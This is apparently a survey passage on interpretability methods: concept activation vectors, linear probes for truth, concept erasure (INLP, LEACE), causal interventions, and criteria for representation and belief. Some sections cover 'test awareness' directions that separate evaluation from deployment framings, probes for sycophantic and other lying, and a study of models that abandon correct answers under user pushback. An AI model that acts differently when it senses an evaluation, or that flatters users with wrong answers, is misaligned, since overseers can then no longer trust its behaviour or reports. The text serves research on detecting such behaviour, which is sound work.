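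Their method, TCAV, measures the share of images in a class, such as "zebra", for which a small step along the vector would raise the network's score for that class. This share is the TCAV score. To check that the result was not due to chance, Kim and colleagues retrained the vector against new random images, typically 500 times, and used a t-test to compare the resulting TCAV scores with 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that instead compares these scores with those of vectors trained to separate one random set of images from another.

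Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, applied TCAV's t-test to pairs that should be unrelated, colour with the class "apron" and texture with "great white shark", and got a significant result every time. They explain that the test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary. All 500 vectors use the same concept images, so they have a component in common, and almost any fixed direction raises the class score for slightly more or less than half the images. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is already 4.5 standard errors from 0.5.

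Pfau and colleagues replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which compares the real vector's score with the scores of vectors trained on shuffled concept labels. This test gave false positives in 5% of the colour tests and 13% of the texture tests. After a correction for multiple testing, it gave none. However, they chose the control classes by intuition, and a network could conceivably use colour to recognise an apron.

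Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild conditions the variance of a concept activation vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this on images, tables and text, and on models that combine images with text. In their test on tabular data, computing the vector as a mean difference gave the lowest variance for a given amount of computing time.

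The TCAV score often doesn't settle as the vector does. It counts only whether each image's sensitivity is positive, so any remaining error in the vector, however small, can flip the sign for images whose sensitivity is close to zero. *α-TCAV* (2026) gives the same warning. To deal with this, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using one large random set to get a stable vector and averaging over many smaller sets to get a stable score.

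Their analysis keeps the concept images fixed, so the vector converges to a direction that may still depend on which striped images the researcher collected. This dependence can be large. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained vectors for the same 32 concepts in the same scene-recognition network, once with images from ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, with an average AUC above 85%, but the two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078. For "rock", the AUCs were 92.6% and 82.8%, and the cosine similarity was −0.024.

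Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors disagree because the collections differ in what their images show. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. The network may still encode "rock" in only one way. A filter also depends on what else varies in the data, so two collections can give different filters for the same pattern. Some of the disagreement may also be sampling noise, and comparing vectors from two halves of the same collection would show how much.

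### One concept, many prompts

Noël made that comparison for language models, using different prompts instead of different image collections. To build a direction for test awareness, a researcher gives the model the same tasks in two framings, one that announces an evaluation and one that suggests ordinary use, and subtracts the average activations for one from those for the other. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and tested all 36 pairs, keeping the task text byte-identical.

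Across ten models, two directions built from the same pair of framings but separate halves of the tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995. For two directions built from different pairs, the average was 0.375. So a direction can barely change when the tasks are resampled and still change by 68 degrees when someone rewords the prompt. Adding more tasks wouldn't have revealed this, because a single task was enough to recover a framing pair's direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9925.

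The variation between directions split up as follows.

| Source | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Common to all framings | 27.3% |
| Wording of the evaluation framing | 39.9% |
| Wording of the deployment framing | 31.5% |

Some of the 36 pairs have a framing in common, which raises the average similarity. The implied cosine similarity between directions from two pairs with no framing in common is only about 0.27. Averaging the 36 directions could help, because the average would have a cosine similarity of about 0.83 with the part that all framings share, compared with about 0.52 for a direction from one pair.

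The choice of framing also affected comparisons between models. Noël scored four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with each of the 36 pairs. The score rose with model size for 21 pairs and fell for 15, and the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both results lie within this range. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine framings, if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

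Noël used swapped prompt pairs and random vectors to measure how high a meaningless direction scores. The random vectors were made as similar from one layer to the next as the real directions. The real directions fell below the random-vector level in six of seven models, but below the swapped-pair level in only three. Over longer stretches of layers, the random vectors change faster than the real directions, so they have more chances at a high score when only the best layer counts. Noël therefore relies mainly on the swapped pairs.

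One person chose the 36 framings, so the exact shares could differ for another set. Different directions may also work equally well for some purposes. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but steered the model about equally well. This result supports using any of them to steer, but makes it harder to claim that one of them is the direction in which the model encodes the behaviour.

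### Features that correlate with the label

A direction can also be stable because every sample and every prompt contains the same confound. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe is likely to use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are enough to classify every example correctly.

Suppose, for example, that h₁ encodes the concept and h₂ encodes something else, such as the topic of the text. The positive examples are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The sign of h₁ alone gives every label, but an SVM with a large C gives both features a weight of ½. The nearest examples are then 1.41 from the boundary, compared with 1 when only h₁ is used. Adding h₂ increases this distance because its sign matches the label on the two examples closest to the h₁-only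 boundary. A new positive example at (1, −1) would lie exactly on the SVM's boundary.

Balancing the data set as a whole doesn't fix this. If each class has as many examples at the far point as at the near one, h₂ has no overall correlation with the label, but the SVM's weights stay the same. Balancing does improve the mean difference, whose direction becomes (1, 0). With 90% of the examples at the near points, it would be 34 degrees away from (1, 0).

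Kumar, Tan and Sharma also tested a representation whose only feature was for the network's main task. A probe for the absent concept was about 50% accurate, which is chance level, when the concept and main-task labels were uncorrelated, and its accuracy rose as the correlation grew. If the two labels agree on 90% of examples, a probe that uses only the main-task feature gets 90% of the concept labels right, even on held-out examples with the same correlation.

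### Truth probes and negation

Probes for truth are the best-studied case in language models. Researchers train them on simple true and false statements. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, so such probes could be detecting something other than truth.

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country belong together? |
| --- | --- | --- |
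| Beijing is in China. | yes | yes |
| Beijing is in France. | no | no |
| Beijing is not in China. | no | yes |
| Beijing is not in France. | yes | no |

The two properties always agree in the affirmative statements and always disagree in the negated ones. A probe trained only on the affirmative statements could therefore learn either property, however much data we use.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measures this failure at different layers. Probes trained on the simplest factual statements were nearly perfect on them from layer 4 onward. On the negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning that they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. This result would be expected if the probes detect whether the parts of a statement belong together.

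In the middle layers, the same kind of probe transferred well to negated statements. This makes sense if the network first represents the association and later combines it with the negation. Truth is then an XOR of the two, which takes a non-linear step to compute. Accuracy on affirmative statements was high before and after the change, so it did not show which layers to use.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark trained mean-difference probes on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on statements that one number is smaller. Accuracy was 7% for Llama-2-13B and 55% for Llama-2-70B. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a baseline classifier that used only the wording of the statements, trained and tested on the same two sets, was 0% accurate. A classifier that learns which numbers tend to come first in true "larger" statements will get the "smaller" ones backwards,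 and the 13B probe behaved much as if it had done the same.

The wording baseline was 35% accurate on transfer from affirmative to negated statements about cities. Because wording cues gave the wrong label more often than the right one, a truth probe that does well on this transfer can't be relying on wording alone.

### Is there one direction for truth?

Data sets differ in more ways than negation and number words. The post *How well do truth probes generalise?* compares about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight fitting methods, ten layers and 18 data sets that range from film reviews to science questions. It trains each probe on one data set and tests it on all the others. A probe's "recovered accuracy" on a new data set is its accuracy there divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that data set.

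In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best, a mean-difference probe trained on a text-classification set, averaged 92.8%. But recovered accuracy can make a probe look better than it is. On a yes-or-no data set where the best probe gets 62%, guessing gets 50%, which is a recovered accuracy of 81%. The data sets also formed three clusters that matched the three papers they came from, so the format of the questions probably influenced the directions.

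Correcting the mean difference by the inverse covariance matrix improved its results on the data set it came from but worsened them on the others. A commenter who had worked on *The Geometry of Truth* reported the same pattern. The correction cancels whatever else varies in the training data, and another data set may need a different correction.

In newer tests, probes transfer between some kinds of truth but not others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another. They failed to detect sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) or what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUC of only about 0.28 on the five types of truth.

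The same paper finds that the sycophancy direction was closer to the other truth directions in base models than in the chat models made from them. A direction found in one version of a model may therefore not carry over to the next.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. The paper takes this as evidence that domain-general truth directions exist, but that conclusion needs a further test, because the probe could have combined a separate direction for each domain. Suppose truth moves the activation along one direction for statements about geography and along a perpendicular one for statements about a user's work. The sum of the two directions classifies both kinds of statement, even though the model has no common direction for truth. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many perpendicular directions, so one sum could cover many domains.

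Leaving a whole data set out of training gives a better test, because a probe that only sums separate directions for its training domains wouldn't help on a domain it wasn't trained on. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an answer is correct. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, transferred poorly to the other data sets, although probes trained on each of those data sets worked well on that same data set. Training on three data sets and testing on a fourth raised transfer in all five instruction-tuned models. For Qwen2-7B, the gains were 31 percentage points on one set of questions and 28 on another. GPT-2 models gained at most 5.2 points.

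These results suggest that the truth directions found on many factual data sets share a component but also have components specific to each data set. The results fit this account better than they fit a single truth direction or wholly separate ones. The shared component doesn't seem to cover some kinds of lying. Training a probe on one data set can't separate the shared component from the specific ones, however many examples the data set has.

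### Varying the suspected correlate

The remedy for a confound is to vary it independently of the concept. Let s be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let t be +1 or −1 for the suspected correlate, and suppose that the activation is

h = s·a + t·c + everything else

where a is the direction for truth and c the direction for the correlate. If both values of s and of t are equally common, and the rest is unrelated to truth, the difference between the class means is 2(a + ρc), where ρ is the correlation between s and t. With a and c of equal length and at right angles, the mean difference is 42 degrees away from a when ρ is 0.9, and 27 degrees when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is zero, the correlate drops out.

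The four statements about Beijing are a design of this kind. Using equal numbers of each makes truth independent of negation, and also of whether the city and country belong together. Using all four versions of every statement also matches the sets in topic and difficulty. This helps with the SVM's problem, in which the correlate agreed with the label only on the borderline examples. Each country also needs to appear as often in true statements as in false ones.

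Accuracy should then be reported separately for each of the four groups. A probe that detects only the association gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong, and its average accuracy of 50% would not show that all the errors are on negated statements.

With images, a program can often change the correlated feature without changing anything else. Pfau and colleagues trained a network on images of tissue samples after raising the contrast of the cancerous ones. They then measured the network's true sensitivity to contrast on each test image by changing the contrast by 3% and recording how much the prediction changed. TCAV's estimates had a rank correlation of −0.09 with these values, no better than chance. The researchers' own method, which takes a full step along the vector instead of using the slope, reached 0.85.

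This is hard to do for some correlates. For example, it's hard to write true and false statements to which a language model assigns equal probability. The researcher can instead look for data in which the correlation is reversed. The commenter on the truth-probe post found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability Llama-2-70B assigned to it was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish translations. People rarely write true negations such as "Beijing is not in France". Truth probes still often transferred well to these sets, which they could not have done if they detected only likelihood.

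If the prompts come in six framings or the statements in ten topics, each refit used to measure stability should leave out a whole framing or topic instead of a random fifth of the examples. In Noël's data, dropping random tasks would have moved the direction by about two degrees at most, while changing the framings moved it by 68 degrees.

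## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Networks encode a good deal of information that doesn't help with their task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this by choosing training data that made a property useless. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard set of 392,702 training pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was the same in every pair, so it couldn't help the network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained a second network on an equally large random sample with mixed tenses. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

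The table gives the accuracy of their probes on a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

These probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so they weren't linear. The words that carried the label differed between the training and test sentences, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising them.

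Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When networks trained on all the pairs started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But accuracy was still 63.1% for a network that started from random vectors and was trained only on the past tense, compared with 63.8% for mixed tenses. The rules for picking out past-tense pairs reproduced only 89% of the tense labels in the probing data, so some other tenses probably got into the training set.

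Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with a synthetic task. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and the researchers inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

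The units best for decoding may also differ from those the output depends on. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested this on four image classifiers in *Much Easier Said Than Done*. For each image class, they sorted a layer's units into 16 equal groups by two measures: how much more strongly a unit responded to the class than to other images, and how active it was overall. They trained a linear probe for the class on each group, then set the whole group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

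Probes did best on groups that responded much more, or much less, to the class than to other images. Ablating the groups that responded much less did no harm. Ablating the group that was both most selective for the class and most active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, ablating that group pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places.

Part of this pattern may come from the intervention itself, because setting a unit to zero is a bigger change if the unit is usually active. Still, the result shows that ranking units by decoding accuracy doesn't identify the ones a network relies on.

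### Removing a property and measuring the damage

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removes a property from the activations of a running network and measures how much worse the network gets at its task. It uses iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method Ravfogel and colleagues published the same year.

1. Train a linear probe for the property. Elazar and colleagues used a linear SVM.
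2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of directions the probe ignores. For a single weight vector ŵ of length one, this replaces h by h − (ŵ·h)ŵ. A probe for several classes has several weight vectors, and the projection removes them all.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations, and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

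Elazar and colleagues applied the combined projection to BERT's activations just before its word-prediction layer. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before the intervention.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
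| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The last column is essential, because deleting hundreds of directions lowers accuracy whatever they encode. For parts of speech, deleting the probe's directions lowers accuracy far more than deleting random ones. The evidence for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, is much weaker than the drop from 94% to 7% suggests. BERT has only 768 features per layer, and deleting 738 random directions already lowers accuracy to 12%.

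Removing information about phrase boundaries did not hurt BERT's performance, although a probe could decode it accurately. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT no longer uses this information by the last layer.

INLP may also remove other properties that correlate with the target. "Amnesic Probing" tested for this by giving the network the correct label as an extra input and retraining the output layer. This restored word prediction for most properties, but only to 74% for dependency labels, which shows that the projection for those labels had also removed other information.

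In these tests, the input included the word BERT had to predict. BERT's original training task hides that word, and accuracy on that task is about 57% before anything is removed. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55%. Removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, so the slight gain in the table doesn't appear on the task BERT was trained for.

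### What a single projection leaves behind

Many researchers use a shorter test, in which they ablate only the probe's own direction. They take a large drop in task accuracy as evidence that the network uses the property, and a negligible drop as evidence that it doesn't. In both cases, they assume that the ablation removed the property. Jiang checked this by training a new probe on the ablated activations.

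The main experiments used four-layer networks with several architectures and three tasks: tracking parity, tracking how a series of swaps rearranges three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After one direction was ablated, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. In the transformer that counted brackets, ablation reduced the network's task accuracy by almost a third, while the probe's accuracy was 1.000 before and after.

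Jiang explains this with an activation that contains the target twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads only the first copy, ablating its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy. The network's output collapses if it uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second. The information is still in the layer in both cases, so the drop in task accuracy can't show whether the network needs it.

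An L2 penalty would make the probe weight both copies equally, and one projection would then remove both. The same problem still arises with such a probe when its weight vector differs from the pattern. In the earlier example with h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, the best filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Projecting out the filter leaves

h′ = (s/2 + n, s/2 + n)

and a new probe can still predict s with 69% accuracy. A second round of INLP removes (1, 1) and leaves nothing at all. It has then deleted n as well as s. If the network needed n for something else, the damage would look like evidence that it used s.

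LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this by reading with the filter and subtracting along the pattern. For a property with two classes, it computes

h′ = h − δ × (w·(h − μ)) / (w·δ)

where μ is the mean activation, δ is the difference between the class means, and w = Σ⁻¹δ is the unpenalised least-squares filter. In the example, this gives h′ = (n, n), so s is gone and n is untouched.

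After this step, both classes have the same mean, and a linear probe trained on the same activations with squared error or logistic loss can do no better than a constant guess. LEACE changes the activations less on average than any other linear map (with an added constant) that achieves this. It requires no loop or stopping rule, but it does require a good estimate of Σ, which is hard to get when there are more features than examples. Like INLP, it removes only what linear probes can read, so the network may still recover the property through a non-linear step.

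### Erasing a whole subspace

Jiang then used INLP to delete up to 100 of 128 directions in the same networks, and compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions. For some of these networks, the table gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the network's accuracy above chance, averaged over four training runs.

| Task | Network | New probe's accuracy after erasure | Loss, probe's subspace | Loss, random subspace |
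| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | Transformer | 66% | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity | Mamba | 51% | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity | LSTM | 86% | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Swaps | Transformer | 19% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Brackets | Transformer | 31% | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Ablating a single direction had lowered performance by at most 4.9% on parity and swaps, which alone would suggest that these networks barely use what the probes read. The bracket networks must be tested with fewer ablated directions, because removing 100 random ones already does great damage. With 32 directions removed, the transformer's performance fell by 0.83 when they spanned the probe's subspace and by 0.04 when they spanned a random one.

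The erasure was often incomplete. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and architecture, INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in at least one run before the new probe fell to chance (50% for parity, 17% for swaps and 9% for brackets). In larger pretrained networks that Jiang fine-tuned, the probe fell to chance within 256 directions in only 4 of 16 cases. Jiang treats the losses there as a lower limit on the losses full erasure would cause.

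Incomplete erasure also limits what the drops in performance can show. After the erasure, a new probe could still read parity from the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 86% accuracy, even though the network had lost nearly all its ability to do the task. This shows that the network depends on the deleted directions, and the random control makes it unlikely that deleting just any 100 directions would have had the same effect. But by Jiang's own argument against ablating single directions, it can't show that the network fails without the information, because much of the information was still there.

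One run of the parity Mamba gave the cleanest erasure and the opposite result. Erasing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but the network still solved the task. This is puzzling because the erasure was in the last of the four layers, where little computation remains. Parity may have survived in a non-linear form.

These tests can also be unreliable if researchers train the probe on one vector and ablate another. Mamba's software returns each block's output separately from the running total it will be added to, so someone might train a probe on the total before the addition and ablate the total after it. In Jiang's Mamba, these two vectors differed by 31% in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end.

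### Scoring an intervention

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score interventions on completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully the intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. They measure both by training separate validation probes and applying them to the activation before and after the intervention. Control-task research uses "selectivity" for a different quantity.

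Suppose an intervention should change a sentence's subject from singular to plural. If the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the intervention should instead remove the information about number, the target is 0.5 for each value. A probability of 0.9 for either value is 0.4 away from that target, out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the validation probe's probabilities for another property, measured as a fraction of the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its low completeness keeps its reliability low.

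Canby and colleagues tested this on BERT with sentences such as "The boy with the keys opens the door", hiding the verb and having BERT choose it. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the number of the distracting noun ("keys"). The table gives final-layer scores at each method's most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
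| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlterRep | moves the activation across INLP's boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | changes the activation to fool a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | removes directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes a small subspace found by adversarial training | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same probes, so the large gap between them arises because AlterRep changes the number, while INLP deletes it. In layers 1 to 9, the non-linear methods were more reliable than AlterRep.

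Before any intervention, BERT chose the right verb form in 98.6% of cases. The subject's number determines the verb form, so BERT presumably uses that number. An intervention that leaves accuracy unchanged has therefore probably failed. More reliable interventions generally reduced accuracy more, which supports the scores. But the study covers one model and one task, and it measures selectivity on only one other property, so an intervention could damage many other properties and still score well.

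The low completeness of the removal methods may partly come from the way Canby and colleagues measure it. The score falls when a validation probe is confident, even if the probe is wrong. They also point out that English nouns always have grammatical number, so the validation probes were never trained on activations without it. An unexpected answer may therefore reflect an unfamiliar input rather than number information that INLP left behind.

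Jiang's method of training a new probe avoids this, but it only tests whether the information is still in the activation. The later layers aren't retrained, so they may not be able to use what the new probe finds. Canby and colleagues make this point about earlier critics of concept removal, who had tested whether a fine-tuned model could recover the property. Reporting both measurements would distinguish an intervention that left the information in place from one that only moved it to where the network can't use it.

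### An effect through a pathway the network doesn't use

An intervention can also change the output although the network doesn't normally use the direction. Makelov and colleagues described this danger for interchange interventions in a paper published in 2024. Suppose an activation has three features:

- h₁ equals the concept s, which is +1 or −1, but no later layer reads it.
- h₂ is zero on every ordinary input, although later layers would respond if it weren't.
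- h₃ also equals s, and later layers use it.

The output is h₃ + 2h₂, which equals s on ordinary inputs. A probe with weights (1, 1, 0) reads s perfectly. If an input has s = −1 and activation (−1, 0, −1), replacing the activation's component along (1, 1, 0) with the value from an input with s = +1 gives (0, 1, −1). The output then changes from −1 to +1, as if the concept had changed.

The network never uses this direction to carry s. The swap worked because it turned a difference in h₁ into a change in h₂, which is normally inactive. Ablating the direction would be just as misleading, because it gives (s/2, −s/2, s), for which the output is zero whatever the value of s.

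A researcher can detect this by removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeating the swap. In this example, the remaining direction is (0, 1, 0). Both inputs have h₂ = 0, so swapping it has no effect. The danger is greatest for methods such as DAS that search for the direction that most effectively changes the output.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to how the directions had been trained and evaluated. For a particular direction, it helps to measure how much ordinary inputs vary along the part of it that later layers read. In the example they don't vary at all, so the answer is clear, but in a real network the variation may be small but not zero.

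### Does a more accurate probe have a larger effect?

Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing a property (p = 0.87). With only six properties, a rank correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a strong relationship. Raw accuracy is also a poor measure here, because the named-entity probe was the most accurate at 93.5%, but always guessing the most common label gives 86.1%. When each probe's accuracy is measured as its gain over always guessing the most common label, the rank correlation with the damage is 0.77.

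Even this correlation is hard to interpret, because ranking the properties by damage gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. The results for these six properties are therefore not evidence for or against the claim that accuracy predicts causal effect.

Comparing layers of one network keeps the property the same. Jiang did this with pretrained models fine-tuned to count brackets, ablating a single direction at each layer.

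| Model | Most accurate probe | Largest drop from ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba-130M | layer 23 (99.0%) | layer 19 (46.3 points) |
| Pythia-160M | layer 11 (98.8%) | layer 7 (30.2 points) |
| Pythia-410M | layer 22 (98.8%) | layer 9 (21.2 points) |

At Mamba's layer 23, where the probe was nearly perfect, ablation caused a drop of only 0.67 points. The drops varied greatly between the four fine-tuned copies of each model, with standard deviations of about 20 points, but in all three models the layer where ablation did the most damage came before the layer where the probe did best. Each ablation removed only one direction, so a small drop at a late layer doesn't show that the model has stopped using the information there. The least-squares probes in "Pretty Linear Liars" also decoded very well but had almost no effect.

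Less accurate probes can fail in the same way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both text and images. They took the direction between the mean activations for text and for images, and ablated it while the models solved text-only problems. BAGEL, a model that can both interpret and generate images, has a separate direction for each ability. A probe using only the direction for interpreting images was 73% accurate, but ablating this direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning, while ablating the direction for generating images did.

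In Chameleon-7B, the corresponding direction accounted for only 0.14% of the activations' squared length at layer 5, after subtracting the mean. Ablating it there lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on a logic task by 5.6. A direction can therefore have a large effect on task accuracy even if activations barely vary along it.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of Gemma-2-2B with sparse features and identified which features contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. Ablating the features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating the features that contributed only to the next token changed it every time and left the average score at 101.8.

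Some separation was to be expected, since the researchers chose the first set of features partly because they did not contribute to the token. A single token is also a narrow test, because recognising toxicity might affect only what the model writes several words later. Many features contributed to both the probe's score and the token, and ablating these lowered the score and changed the token in 38% of cases. For truthfulness, the separation was weaker in Gemma, and in Llama-3.2-1B the features unique to the probe had almost no effect on its score.

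*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), a study of sycophancy, reports that ablating the directions of better probes has larger effects. Aamir and Bin Adil asked language models factual questions and objected to correct answers. Sometimes a model then switched to a wrong answer. The researchers computed a mean-difference direction between episodes with and without a switch, matched by question, and measured its AUC on held-out questions. Before collecting data, they set 0.70 as the minimum AUC for a usable direction. They then ablated the direction at every layer in three models.

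| Model | AUC | Change in the rate of wrong switches | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the ablation in Qwen2.5-7B had a clear effect, reducing the rate from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters but statistical significance doesn't, since the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B also beat its shuffled-label control. They decline to derive a general threshold from three models.

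Three models can't support the broader conclusion either. If AUC had no bearing on the effect, the probe with the highest AUC would still have the largest effect one time in three. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction may matter as much as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The null result for Llama is firmer, but its answers became repetitive in 13% of episodes, with and without the ablation. The models also differ in size and training, and the AUCs have no confidence intervals, although each comes from only 61 to 84 questions.

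A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, had an AUC of 0.720. If it follows the pattern of the other three, ablating its direction would have no effect, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed that run because of a spending limit they had set in advance.

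## How accurate must a probe be, and what else must it show, to support a claim about representation?

No level of accuracy is enough on its own. A highly accurate probe may read information that the network does not use, and when the network represents something incorrectly, a probe that reads that representation correctly will not match the true labels. Two philosophical accounts list what else a probe must show.

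### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network at the layer under study. The earlier layers turn each input into an activation, and the later layers turn that activation into an output. The activations represent a property, such as a word's part of speech, if they meet three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
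- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

The argument for these criteria is that we talk about representations to explain what a system does. Information that the network doesn't use can't explain its successes. The explanation should also cover failures, so if a network succeeds by treating nouns as nouns, it should sometimes fail because it treats a noun as a verb.

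Harding proposes a test for each criterion. The activations carry information about a property if a probe's average loss on held-out data is below a chosen threshold.

To test whether a network uses a property, the researcher changes an activation so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give roughly the same predictions. If the network uses the property, its output should then get worse in the way one would expect from losing that information. Suppose a network continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it uses the subject's grammatical number, removing that information should move both towards 50%. A switch to "was" and "were" might also make the output worse, but it wouldn't show that the network uses grammatical number.

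To test for misrepresentation, a researcher changes the activation so that probes predict the true label, which should improve the model's output. In Harding's example, BERT misclassifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation so that probes predict "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

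Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. An intervention should affect every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in, which in practice means training several probes and checking the intervention's effect on each.

As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were the same as carrying information in this sense, nothing could misrepresent. Harding avoids the problem by using mutual information, which describes the activations for all inputs together. The activations can carry a lot of information about words' parts of speech even if the activation for "waltzes" misrepresents that of "waltzes".

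### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when it makes sense to say that a language model believes something. They look for an internal marker of truth that meets four criteria, each of which is a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: the marker is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. The reason is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well.
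- Coherence: the marker respects logic and doesn't depend on phrasing. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. Without this, it would be unclear what the model believed.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works for cities, numbers and other subjects. A direction that means "true" for one subject and "false" for another fails. This criterion is there for the researcher's benefit, because only a uniform marker can reveal beliefs on questions whose answers the researcher doesn't know.
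- Use: the model relies on the marker, together with other information, to decide what to write.

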